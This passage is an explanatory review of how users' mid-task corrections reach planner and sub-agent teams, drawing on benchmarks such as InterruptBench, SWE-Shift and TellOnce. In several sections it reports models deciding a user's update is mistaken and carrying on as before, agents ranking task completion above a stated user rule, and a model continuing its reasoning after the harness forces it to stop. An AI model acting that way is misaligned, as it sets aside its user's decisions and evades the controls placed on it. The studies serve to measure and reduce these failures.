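# Correcting a running team of AI agents: how a user's mid-task change should reach the planner and every sub-agent

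## Planners, sub-agents and the ways a user can interrupt them

An AI agent is a language model that software calls repeatedly so that the model can search, write files, run programs or send messages until a task is complete. For long tasks, developers often run several agents as a team. One agent, the planner, splits the user's request into sub-tasks and gives each one to another agent, called a sub-agent. The planner is also called an orchestrator, lead, manager or parent, and a sub-agent is also called an executor, worker, child or teammate. Such a run can go on for hours, and a user watching it may notice a mistake well before the end, such as wrong figures or an instruction that the planner misread.

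The user can then send a correction, which is a message or an action that changes what the running task should do. Its effect depends on which agent receives it, when the software delivers it, and whether anything passes it on to the rest of the team. A correction can travel down from the planner to its sub-agents, up from a sub-agent to its planner, or sideways between sub-agents of the same planner. Few experiments have tested these routes directly, so much of what we can say about teams rests on design papers and product manuals, which describe how messages move but do not show that the agents act on them.

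### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a text from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the text, and sends the whole text to the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message.

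Bolin calls everything from the user's request to that closing message one turn, which may contain hundreds of tool calls. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which describes the company's Copilot agent, defines a turn as one model call and its consequences, so one request usually takes several turns. Most documents about interruption, including GitHub's own, use Bolin's sense, so a message held until "the end of the turn" may be delayed for a long time.

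A model's context is the text it receives at a given call. The harness sends the history again at every call, and a user's remark that is missing from it has no effect on the next step. The context window is the upper limit on the context's length, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. When a conversation nears that limit, many harnesses replace the history with a summary. This could erase an early correction, since Anthropic warns that a careless summary can drop a detail whose importance only becomes clear later.

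New material, including the user's messages, goes at the end of the context. When a setting changes during a conversation, Codex appends a message about the change and leaves the earlier message as it was, so that the provider can reuse its computation for the unchanged opening of the text. After a correction, the context therefore normally holds the old instruction and all the work done under it, followed by the new instruction that contradicts them.

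### Delegation messages

A planner starts a sub-agent with a tool call. It writes a delegation message that describes the sub-task, and the harness opens a new agent with that message as its request. Anthropic tells developers who build on Claude Code, its coding agent, that this message is the only content they can pass from the planner to an ordinary sub-agent, so it has to include any file path, error message or decision the sub-agent needs. The sub-agent has its own instructions and tools, but none of the conversation between the user and the planner. When it finishes, only its final message goes back to the planner, which may shorten it before the user reads it. A fork, unlike an ordinary sub-agent, begins with a copy of the planner's conversation, but that copy includes only what the user had written up to that point.

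According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), each sub-agent needs a delegation message with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. An early version of that system allowed short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. This happened even though the user had changed nothing, because the sub-agents had only the planner's wording to tell them what the user wanted. When a user does change the task, every delegation message already sent may be out of date.

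*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes unusually clearly how a planner and its sub-agents exchange information. The system solves puzzles from computer-security contests. When the planner calls a tool named Delegate, the framework pauses the planner and starts a sub-agent with an empty conversation history. The sub-agent works until it calls FinishTask with a summary. The framework then shuts it down and gives the summary to the planner. The planner receives the sub-agent's commands and failed attempts only if the summary mentions them.

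However, all the agents in D-CIPHER work in the same Linux environment, so each can open files that another has changed. Agents with separate contexts may therefore still see the effects of a correction in a shared environment, though they can't tell from a changed file alone who wanted the change or why.

### Why a correction stays where it lands

When a user types a correction to one sub-agent, the harness adds it to that agent's context. The planner and the other sub-agents don't receive it unless an agent passes it on or the harness has code that copies it to them. Likewise, a correction typed to the planner doesn't change the delegation messages that running sub-agents already have.

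Some designers deliberately hide the overall task from sub-agents. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, a system whose planner lays out the work as a graph of sub-tasks, each with named inputs and outputs. The sub-agents are "not exposed to the original global task". Instead, a coordinator assembles each sub-agent's context from the planner's instruction and the outputs of earlier sub-tasks. The task is hidden so that each sub-agent has less to reason about and can run on a smaller, cheaper model.

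The same narrowness would make corrections difficult. Suppose a user could tell one VeriMAP sub-agent, mid-task, to report in euros instead of dollars. The sub-agent has never had the whole request, so it could not work out which other parts of the job depend on the currency. Its corrected output could also fail a test, because VeriMAP's planner writes tests for each sub-task in advance, and one of them might expect dollars. The coordinator would then retry, up to three times by default, before asking the planner for a new plan and restarting from the top, and the original request would still not include the user's change. Xu and colleagues did not study user corrections, so this is only an inference from their design, but it suggests that a correction may have to change the checks on the work as well as the instructions for it.

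How much an agent retains from one step to the next also matters. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes four arrangements of a system with a planner and an executor (a sub-agent). "Memory" here means the record of earlier steps in the same task. PEAR doesn't include user corrections either, so the consequences below are inferred from the structure rather than tested.

1. Separate memory: each agent keeps its own history. A correction to the sub-agent persists there, but the planner learns of it only if the sub-agent reports it. A correction to the planner persists with the planner, and goes down only when the planner writes it into an instruction.
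2. Shared memory: both agents read and update one record. A correction entered there is available to both from their next model calls, and nobody has to forward it.
3. No memory: neither agent has the earlier steps. A correction affects the step at which it arrives and is then gone, unless the harness also adds it to the standing request. Otherwise the planner may well issue the old instruction again.
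4. Planner-only memory: the sub-agent works from the planner's current instruction alone. Here the planner is the right place for a correction, since one given to the sub-agent would not outlast the step.

Shared memory may be a good remedy for a team of two, but with ten sub-agents it fills each context with the work of the other nine. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, and gives this as a reason for using sub-agents with clean contexts, which may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. An agent that reads a shared record must also work out whether a remark addressed to another agent applies to its own work. Developers therefore have good reasons to keep contexts separate, but then something has to relay the user's corrections to the sub-agents.

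### Four kinds of interruption

A stop, usually called cancellation in software documentation, is an order to end work without any new direction. A user can easily combine it with a new request. For example, in Kiro, a coding tool, a user who has a message waiting can press Ctrl+C to cancel the current operation and send the message as a new prompt.

The agent, rather than the user, triggers an approval. When the agent is about to do something that needs permission, the harness holds the action until the user allows or refuses it. The user judges only that action, at a time set by the agent's progress, and a refusal without further instructions gives the agent no new goal. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that a Codex user who is looking at the main conversation may get an approval request from a sub-agent's thread that is not on the screen. The user then has to decide about a step whose history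 they may not have read.

A queued message waits until the agent's turn is over. Trigger.dev, a platform for running agents, queues messages sent mid-response by default and processes them one at a time in order of arrival. Queuing works well for an additional request ("then fix the tests as well") but poorly for a correction, because the agent first finishes work the user has already seen is wrong.

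The remaining kind is a correction delivered between steps, which many products call steering. According to GitHub, Copilot's harness keeps the message in a separate queue and inserts it as a new user message before the next model call in the same turn. If the agent has already committed to a tool call, that call finishes first. If the turn ends before the message is inserted, the harness moves it to the front of the ordinary queue, so the correction becomes a follow-up without the user doing anything. GitHub advises users to keep such messages short, to avoid sending many in quick succession, and to abort and start again when the change of direction is large. It gives no measurements to support this advice.

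A user's message waits for the gap between steps because that is the first moment when everything is in a known state. In the ordinary loop, a model call begins with a complete text, and nothing can be added while the model is replying. The harness can discard the half-finished reply, but that amounts to a stop. Tool calls act on the world outside the model, so killing one halfway may leave half a file behind, or a payment that may or may not have gone through. The model also needs the call's result to choose its next step. BAML's *Interruptible Agents* distinguishes a main loop that checks for user input between steps from a more complicated multi-threaded program that can accept input while it works. The multi-threaded program can react sooner, for instance by cancelling, but it can't add text to a model call that has already begun.

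In a team the wait can be much longer. If starting a sub-agent is a tool call and the planner waits for the result, then "after the current tool call" means after the sub-agent's entire job. D-CIPHER pauses its planner for that long. Anthropic's June 2025 research system worked in a similar way, and the company acknowledged that the lead agent could not steer its sub-agents, the sub-agents could not coordinate, and one slow search could hold up the whole system. If the harness lets tool calls finish before delivering a user's correction, the correction would reach such a planner only after the sub-agents had finished their work.

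Newer designs loosen this. In Anthropic's current developer software, a sub-agent runs in the background by default. The call returns at once, the report arrives in a later turn, and the planner waits only when its next action needs that report. OpenAI's Codex waits for all the requested results before giving its combined answer, but meanwhile a user can open a sub-agent's thread or ask the main agent to steer or stop a running sub-agent. OpenClaw, another agent program, has one command for steering the current session's run and another for steering a child run, which the user must identify by number or name. These designs let the user reach more of the agents while they work, but each message still goes to only one agent, and the user has to know which one to choose.

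### The sales report

Suppose a user asks a planner for a sales report. The planner runs three sub-agents. A collects the figures, B writes the analysis, and C emails the regional managers. Partway through, the user opens B's thread and writes "use net revenue, not gross". (Gross revenue is total sales; net revenue is what remains after deductions such as returns and discounts.) By then A has collected gross figures, and C has sent one email.

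Only B has the correction in its context, and B may be unable to carry it out because the figures it got from A are gross. B has to decide whether to look for the returns and discounts itself, ask A for them, or go back to the planner. It also has to decide what to do with the paragraphs it has already written. If B switches to net revenue, the planner may learn of the change only if B mentions it in its final message. If the planner is still working from a request for gross figures, it might mistake B's numbers for an error and put the old ones back.

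Sub-agent A may already have finished, in which case someone has to restart it or give the job to a new sub-agent. C has already emailed the first manager and may be about to write to the second. Changing the agents' context won't undo the email already sent, which leaves open whether the first manager needs another message and who decides.

It isn't even clear how much the user meant to change. They wrote to B, so they may have wanted net revenue only in the analysis. For example, the managers' bonuses may depend on gross sales, in which case the emails were already correct. Or the user may have wanted net revenue throughout, and written to B only because they noticed the mistake in B's thread.

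## InterruptBench: how well one agent takes in a changed request

In the sales report, sub-agent B has the user's message in its context but may still fail to act on it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents complete a task after such a message. Its benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), InterruptBench, was released in April 2026 and tests one agent at a time, with no planner or sub-agents. A language model wrote the simulated user's changes. The message always reaches the agent, so a failure can't be due to another agent not passing it on.

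### How the benchmark works

Zou and colleagues started with WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 human-checked tasks on five kinds of website: a discussion forum, a code-sharing site, a shop, a shop's management pages and a map. The agent clicks, types and moves between pages, making at most 30 model calls by default. A program then checks the result, for example by comparing the agent's answer with the correct one.

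For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the request as a first query and a later message. The two together had to mean the same as the original request, so that the original check still applied. The later message also had to be essential, meaning that the correct answer would be different without it. The authors reviewed the results by hand. Each task has three versions:

- In an addition, the first query leaves something out. A user asks the agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, and later says that the trip starts at Randyland, a Pittsburgh landmark.
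- In a revision, the first query contains a mistake. A user might ask for the best-selling product in March and then write that they meant April. "Use net revenue, not gross" is also a revision.
- In a retraction, the first query contains an unnecessary condition. A user might ask for jackets under $50 and then drop the price limit.

To decide when to interrupt, the researchers let the agent work on the first query alone and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the later message, and let the agent continue. If the first run took 20 actions, the message came after the twelfth. The website stayed as the agent had left it, with any half-completed forms still open. The researchers graded the result only against the final request, so even a perfect answer to the first query would normally fail.

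The main measure is the success curve, SR(k), which is the share of runs that have met the final request within k actions of the message. Let N be the number of runs, and let τᵢ be the number of actions that run i takes after the message before it succeeds. Then

SR(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[τᵢ ≤ k],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If SR(10) is 0.4, then 40% of the runs succeeded within ten actions of the message. A run that never succeeds adds nothing at any value of k.

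### Results for six models

When the later message was an addition, Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks ten actions after the message and 55% after thirty. Sonnet 4.5 went from 40% to 44% over the same interval, and Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. Success rates for revisions and retractions also level off after about ten actions, so an agent that hasn't succeeded by then rarely does later.

The table below gives final success rates for all three types, calculated from the paper's counts of successful and failed runs. The first number in each cell is the percentage of tasks completed when the agent received the later message. The second is the percentage completed by an agent that never received that message but was judged by the same final check.

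| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 / 13 | 54 / 2 | 52 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 / 13 | 41 / 4 | 39 / 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 / 8 | 37 / 5 | 38 / 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 / 12 | 26 / 2 | 30 / 16 |
| Qwen3 | 27 / 8 | 26 / 1 | 28 / 20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 / 8 | 18 / 2 | 19 / 13 |

The captions for the revision and retraction counts swap two labels, so the numbers here follow the main text's definitions, which match its description of the curves. It's unclear which Qwen model the authors tested, because it is listed as Qwen3-Coder-480B in the text but as Qwen3-235B in the result tables.

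Revision is the cleanest test of whether an agent used the message. Almost no run succeeded without the message, because the original request contained a mistake, but Opus completed more than half the tasks when it received the correction. Retraction is a weaker test, because Opus met the final request in 30% of the retraction tasks without being told to drop anything. That shouldn't happen often if every message is essential. In some of these tasks, the extra condition may not have changed the answer.

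With only 165 tasks, chance alone could move a success rate near 50% by seven or eight percentage points either way. The gap between Opus and Mistral is far larger than that, but the gap between Sonnet and Haiku isn't.

### What the message changed, and what it cost

Zou and colleagues also paired each interrupted run with the run on the same task that never got the message. For Opus under addition, 70 tasks succeeded only with the message, 21 succeeded both ways, 73 failed both ways, and one succeeded only without the message. For each of the six models, between one and five tasks under addition succeeded only without the message, so an added detail seldom made a run fail that would otherwise have passed.

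Many agents produced more tokens in response to additions that they still failed to handle. In tasks that failed both with and without the message, the message increased Haiku's output by an average of 2,624 tokens, Sonnet's by 1,128 and Opus's by 351. For Qwen and Mistral, the increase was about 50 tokens or less. The number of actions changed little, so the extra tokens probably went into reasoning about what to do. A user watching Haiku could easily have mistaken this activity for progress.

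Opus used on average 785 fewer tokens and about four fewer actions after a revision than when it never learned of the mistake. All six models took fewer actions after a retraction, possibly because an agent can spend a long time searching for something that a wrong date or an unnecessary filter has made impossible to find.

The researchers also report that the message hardly changed the resources used in tasks that agents completed both with and without it, and take this as a sign that agents reuse their earlier work instead of starting over. But these tasks require the least adaptation, since an agent can complete them without the message. The 70 tasks that Opus completed only with the message are better evidence. Opus took about two fewer actions in these tasks than in the run without the message, which makes a full restart unlikely in most of them.

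### Several messages, early and late

In another experiment, the first query had several faults, and up to three messages corrected them one at a time. Opus completed 5% of the tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Mistral reached only 14% with three. An agent that has received only one of the three messages still lacks information it needs, so the rise doesn't show that interruption itself helps.

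It is more useful to compare three messages with one when the agent ends up with everything it needs either way. Opus reached 42% with three messages and 52–55% with one, and DeepSeek reached 21% and 26–30%. Sonnet and Haiku did about as well either way, so splitting a correction into pieces seems to hurt some models and not others. DeepSeek fell from 35 tasks to 34 between the second and third messages, which is too small a drop to support the researchers' view that later updates interfered with earlier ones.

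The InterruptBench paper also moves the message to 20%, 40% and 80% of the first run's length, and concludes that large models do better with late messages while smaller ones do worse. The published figures are weak support for this. DeepSeek's results at 40%, 60% and 80% are identical to Haiku's on all five websites, and Mistral's at 80% are identical to Qwen's, which suggests a copying error. Haiku's success rate at 60% is 28% in this experiment, although the main results imply 38%. Opus improved from 47% with the earliest message to 57% with the latest, but Sonnet fell from 47% to 42%.

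### Hard tasks or badly handled changes?

The paper describes one failure in detail, from the Randyland task. When the user's message came, the agent had already opened the map's directions page, entered a starting point in central Pittsburgh and calculated the route. In the failed run, the agent may have acknowledged the new starting point, but it left the old one in the form and reported times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it changed the "From" field and had the map recalculate both routes before answering. The benchmark classes this message as an addition, but the agent had already guessed a starting point, so it also had to replace that guess.

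Zou and colleagues conclude that agents often continue with outdated assumptions, but they don't count how many failures have this cause. Opus failed 45% of the addition tasks even when it got the message. Some of those failures may be cases like Randyland, while in others the agent may have been unable to operate the website. The researchers could have separated these by running the same tasks with the complete request from the start, but they report no such run. Their only comparison is with an agent that never got the message, which shows that the message helps but not how much its late arrival hurts.

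Opus ends with a success rate of 52–55% and Haiku with 37–38%, whichever type of change they receive. All three versions of a task end with the same request. If changing course were the main difficulty, correcting a mistake would probably be harder than adding a missing detail. The similar rates fit better with the websites themselves being the main difficulty, though they would also appear if every type of interruption did about the same damage.

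InterruptBench's six models date from 2025, and it lacks a comparison with giving the final request all at once, which newer studies include. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested nine models on the same final request, given either all at once or over a conversation in which the user revealed details, revised them and switched tasks. After six such changes, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99% to 80.5% on school mathematics problems, but only from 86% to 80% on software repairs. DeepSeek V3.2's repair score did not change, while three other models, including Mistral Large 3, dropped to zero. At least one of the three, GPT 5.1, did so largely because it used up its allowance of tool calls, so a single average would not show how differently the models failed.

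Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, used 125 tasks to test how eight models handle instructions that the user has replaced or withdrawn. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59% of the tasks when it got the final request in a single message, 34% in a conversation with few changes, and 18% in one with many. The changes lowered scores more than the length of the conversation did. The average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 for a conversation with the same number of turns but no changes, and 0.47 for the changing conversation.

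Zhang and colleagues then gave the agent a correct list of the requirements still in force, while leaving the old conversation in its context. In the medium-difficulty version, this raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.55, still well below the 0.78 for a single message. So even an accurate restatement may not cancel old instructions that the model can still read, and ordinary harnesses leave those instructions in the context, as the previous section explained. The test is severe, though, because the researchers kept a withdrawn condition only if following it would change the result. The user also changed their mind before the agent began the final task rather than in the middle of it.

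Agents can do better when requirements arrive in stages. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models extend existing software in 61 tasks. The models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they got all the requirements at the start and 51.6% when they got them one stage at a time. The later requirements only added to or clarified earlier ones, so everything the user had already asked for still applied. Each stage also gave the agent another working session. Together with the results from Zhang and colleagues, this suggests that mid-task changes do harm mainly by leaving the agent with instructions that no longer apply, and less by arriving late.

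Feng and colleagues also tested what happens when the user reports that something doesn't work. When a stage had failed its checks, the agents fully repaired it within two corrections in only 15.4% of cases. Even when they fixed an individual fault, another stated requirement remained unmet about a fifth of the time.

### A change in the middle of a run

The studies by Tack, Zhang and Feng include comparisons with a complete request, but their changes come between pieces of work. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through. They saved the agent's history and files at a chosen point and continued from there twice, once with no change and once with a scripted change. Because both continuations start from the same state, the unchanged one shows whether the agent could have finished from that point.

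All 17 systems did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones. Of the continuations it completed without a change, it completed only 30% with one. Newer models still have this problem, but the drop overstates the effect of interruption alone because the changed continuations were often harder tasks. They could face extra checks, such as whether the agent had preserved a colleague's work or gathered fresh evidence.

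Most of the changes in SWE-Shift are also unlike a user's correction. Of the 120 scenarios, 30 involve a new requirement, corrective feedback or a revised goal, and 10 involve code that the user edits directly. The other 80 cover events such as a colleague's edit, a changed tool or outdated evidence. Agents did much better with the user's edits than with newly disclosed requirements. Kimi K3 succeeded both with and without the change in 63.5% of the cases with user edits, whereas 13 of the 17 systems never did so when a hidden requirement or fact came to light. It would be worth testing whether users should edit files instead of writing messages, but these results don't prove it because the scenarios differ in other ways.

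Timing affected the strongest systems most. GPT-6 Astra's paired success rate was 20 percentage points lower for late changes than for early ones, and Claude Opus 5's was 12 points lower. Some weaker systems did slightly better with late changes. Zou and colleagues reported the reverse for large and small models, possibly because the messages in their study mostly added information to work that was still usable, while a late change in SWE-Shift can invalidate more of the agent's earlier work.

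These success rates don't show whether a failed agent was still following the old request. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) proposes a direct measure called staleness, which is the share of runs failing after a change of goal whose final answer would have passed under the previous goal. An agent that reports the travel times from central Pittsburgh would count as stale, but one that gets lost on the map website would not. Zou and colleagues could have calculated something similar by also checking their failed runs against the first query.

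### When the model is still reasoning

So far, the new message has arrived between steps. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) examines what happens when it arrives during a step. The study used reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate thoughts before they answer. The models worked on mathematics and programming problems, with no tools or websites to operate.

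The researchers altered each problem and wrote an update that restored the original. For example, a problem might say that a jury awards scores from 0 to y, and the update would correct the range to 1 to y. GPT-5 drafted the changes and the researchers checked them. The model started on the altered problem. The researchers stopped it at points between 10% and 90% of the way through its usual reasoning, inserted the update into the unfinished text, and let it continue. They compared the result with the model's accuracy on the original problem without interruption, so this study does have a baseline in which the model has the complete request from the start.

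Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and fell most when the update came late. For early updates, given 30% of the way through the reasoning, Wu and colleagues attribute about 80% of the errors to what they call self-doubt. The model reads the update, goes back to the original wording, decides that the user may be mistaken, and continues as before, even though it had standing instructions to expect updates and use them. The researchers sorted the failures with GPT-5's help, and its labels agreed with their own in 88% of a sample of 50.

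They also name two failures that occur when the user wants a quicker answer to the same problem. In reasoning leakage, the harness forces the model to stop reasoning, but the model continues inside its answer, which can become up to ten times longer. In one programming task, it worked through unresolved questions in the code comments. In panic, the user asks the model to hurry, and it stops reasoning almost at once and gives a worse answer. This reduced accuracy by up to 30% on difficult problems.

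The researchers wrapped the update in sentences written in the model's own voice, stating that the update came from the user and that the reasoning needed to change. This small addition removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. A reworded version worked about equally well, so the effect doesn't depend on the exact wording.

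The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to the products in the previous section, because their harnesses don't insert text into unfinished reasoning and commercial models generally don't let outsiders do so. Wu and colleagues also tried ending the reasoning and adding the update as an ordinary user message, which is closer to what products do. The models then did better than with a bare insertion, though slightly worse than with the added sentences. The main experiments also used fairly small, openly available models. For a commercial model, GPT-5.4-Mini, the researchers could only imitate the setup by switching off its internal reasoning and having it write out its thoughts in its answer. All three failures appeared in that test too.

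The study also provides evidence about GitHub's advice to abort and start again when the change of direction is large. With the added sentences, continuing usually took less reasoning than starting over would have. But on the harder problems, continuing was less accurate than an uninterrupted run, so starting over may be better when the user cares more about a correct answer than a fast one.

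## Why agents repeat what they were told to stop doing

An agent can accept a correction and still go back to the old plan. In the sales report, sub-agent B might reply that it will use net revenue, rewrite one paragraph, and then use gross revenue in the next. Wu and colleagues found one reason: reasoning models sometimes treat the user's update as a mistake. There are at least three other reasons. The old action is still in the transcript, where the model can copy it. The agent may have the new rule in its context but fail to apply it when it acts. The context or the planner's plan may also contain outdated information.

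Almost all the evidence comes from single agents, and in most of it a program rather than a person pointed out the mistake. For example, *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restarted 12 models from points where an agent had just made an error, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. In one set of tasks, openly available models corrected the error in 57 runs after the harness explained what was wrong and how to fix it, but they later undid the correction in 10 of those runs.

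### Copying from the transcript

When a tool call fails, the harness normally adds the call and its error message to the context so that the model can avoid the same mistake. Gumaan (2026) found in *Feedback That Backfires* that this made small models more likely to repeat the failed call.

The main test used a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and similar things. In each test item, an agent had completed some steps correctly and then made a faulty call, for instance one with a required argument missing. Gumaan calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that call before the attempt, and again once the call and its error message were in the context. The difference is the corrective gain:

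G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + a + e)

Here C is the context before the attempt, a is the failed call, e is the error message, and π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes a when its context is C. G is positive if the record of the failure makes a repeat less likely, as harness designers intend, and negative if it makes a repeat more likely.

G was negative for all six models and averaged −17.38 nats. A change of one nat, the unit of the natural logarithm, multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.72, so an increase of 17.38 nats makes the call about 35 million times more likely. The call can still be unlikely after this increase, because any exact string of that length starts out with an extremely small probability. The increase per token was about 1.03 nats, or a factor of 2.8.

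Gumaan also compared the probabilities of four possible calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it. When the model always chose its most probable next token, it reproduced the failed call exactly in 0% of cases before the failure and 19% after it. The 0% is unsurprising, since Gumaan made the faulty calls by altering correct ones rather than collecting the models' own mistakes. Almost all the repeats after the failure came from the three SmolLM2 models, which repeated the call in 43%, 41% and 27% of cases. The other three models did so in 3% or fewer.

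To find out why repeats became more likely, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, n, which confirmed that the system had received the call but not whether it had worked. This splits the effect into two terms:

copying term = log π(a | C + a + n) − log π(a | C)

meaning term = log π(a | C + a + e) − log π(a | C + a + n)

The copying term measures how much more likely the call becomes just because it is in the context. The meaning term measures how much that likelihood changes when the context also shows that the call failed. The two terms add up to −G. The copying term averaged 14.5 nats and the meaning term 2.8, so copying accounts for 83% of the effect. If the models had used the error message well, the meaning term would have been strongly negative. It was slightly negative in a second test, in which three of the models repaired short Python programs. The models took some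 account of the error there, but copying far outweighed it.

Naming the correct argument in the error message made no measurable difference to whether the model repeated a failed call, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Extra copies of the failed call in the context made a repeat more likely, by 0.71 nats when the error message quoted the call and by 3.33 nats when the same call had failed twice.

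Gumaan tested error messages to a single agent, not corrections from users. If the same mechanism applies to corrections, they would be harder to follow the more often the agent had already done the wrong thing. A message such as "don't use gross revenue" would also add another mention of what the user wants to drop.

The largest model in the study had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether larger models behave this way. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger models because they copied less. A line fitted to the six results reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out, and Gumaan warns against relying on it.

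The closest evidence on larger models comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, including some of the strongest of the time when they answered without reasoning first, but reasoning models did not.

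This effect is broader than the one Gumaan measured, since a new error in the total need not copy an old one. But it suggests that copying explains less of the behavior of agents built on reasoning models. Wu and colleagues' experiments showed that those agents still return to old instructions, so there are probably other causes too.

### A rule the agent has but doesn't follow

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, use the term access-compliance gap for cases where an agent has access to what the user wants but doesn't comply with it. To measure the gap, they went through 32 long coding transcripts, all from one person, and collected 142 cases in which an agent's behavior conflicted with a correction from the user. They turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files before finishing. The task requests never mentioned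 the preferences being checked.

Six models then attempted the tasks with different kinds of help. Without any help, they satisfied 31.6% of the checks. With Mem0, a memory system that looks up relevant notes from past conversations, they satisfied 42.5%. They satisfied 55.0% with a full list of the user's rules in plain language, and 54.0% with a list of only the relevant rules. The figure rose to 70.1% when the researchers also attached an explicit check to each relevant rule and applied it to the agent's work.

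Mem0's low score could partly reflect a failure to find the right notes. The scores for written rules are better evidence of the gap, because those agents had every relevant rule in their context and still failed about 45% of the checks. Sometimes an agent acknowledged the rule, or even repeated it in its plan, but didn't follow it in the finished work. Other times it treated the rule as less important than completing the task.

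TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built to close this gap, works alongside a coding agent without changing the underlying model. When the user sends a message, a language model decides whether it contains a correction that should apply again later. If so, TellOnce records the required behavior as a rule, along with where it applies and any exceptions, and compares the rule with those already stored. It can then add the new rule, or revise or replace an old one. For example, "Be detailed this time" leaves a stored preference for short answers unchanged, but "from now on, be more detailed" revises it.

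TellOnce then tries to write a check for the rule. Ordinary code can check a word limit, but most rules need a language model to judge the evidence. Suppose a user writes, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." If the agent later keeps a workaround but deletes the explanation, the check fails and TellOnce can ask for a revision. If the agent only rewords the explanation, the check passes. The rule doesn't apply in other projects. TellOnce tries each check on a few examples before using it. If it can't produce a reliable check, it gives the agent the rule as guidance only.

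In later tasks, TellOnce selects the relevant rules and can check the agent's work before a tool call, after the agent produces a file, and before the final reply. It can block a call, and it can request up to three revisions per user message.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system by having simulated users correct agents during a set of learning tasks. They then froze what each agent had learned and gave it new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from ClawArena, a benchmark in which the information available to the agent changes, and from the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. The table shows the percentage of rounds or questions in which the agent violated at least one of the user's preferences. Mem0 and PGMem are memory systems, and Zoro is a system of rules for coding agents.

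| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | Zoro | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 99.3 | 73.6 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 100.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 99.0 | 88.1 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 55.4 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 57.8 | 15.6 | 12.6 |
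| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 14.5 |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in every comparison, and its task scores stayed within 1.6 points of the best alternative. Much of the improvement came from writing better rules rather than from checking them. With GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, the violation rate was 73.6% with PGMem and 54.6% when the agent was simply given all of TellOnce's rules as plain text. Selecting only the relevant rules lowered it to 49.8%, and adding checks and revisions lowered it to 34.7%. On MemoryArena, where agents already followed most of the selected rules, checking reduced violations by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. How often agents know a rule but fail to follow it therefore seems to depend heavily on the task. The tests used only three simulated users, and results on ClawArena often varied widely between them.

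In a third benchmark, SWE-Together, the simulated user gave feedback about getting coding tasks right instead of about personal preferences. Zhou and colleagues compared TellOnce with the same agent without memory of earlier tasks. TellOnce raised the quality score of the first version the user received from 36.4 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 for Sol. After further conversation with the user, Luna's final score was 58.2 with TellOnce and 57.6 without it, and Sol's was 68.2 with TellOnce and 62.8 without it.

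TellOnce would do little for a user who corrects an agent during a run. It doesn't store instructions that apply only to the current task, so "use net revenue in this report" would not become a rule. "Always use net revenue in sales reports" would become one, but the agent would get it no earlier than the user's next message. Until then, the agent would have the correction only as a message in its context.

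### Information that has gone out of date

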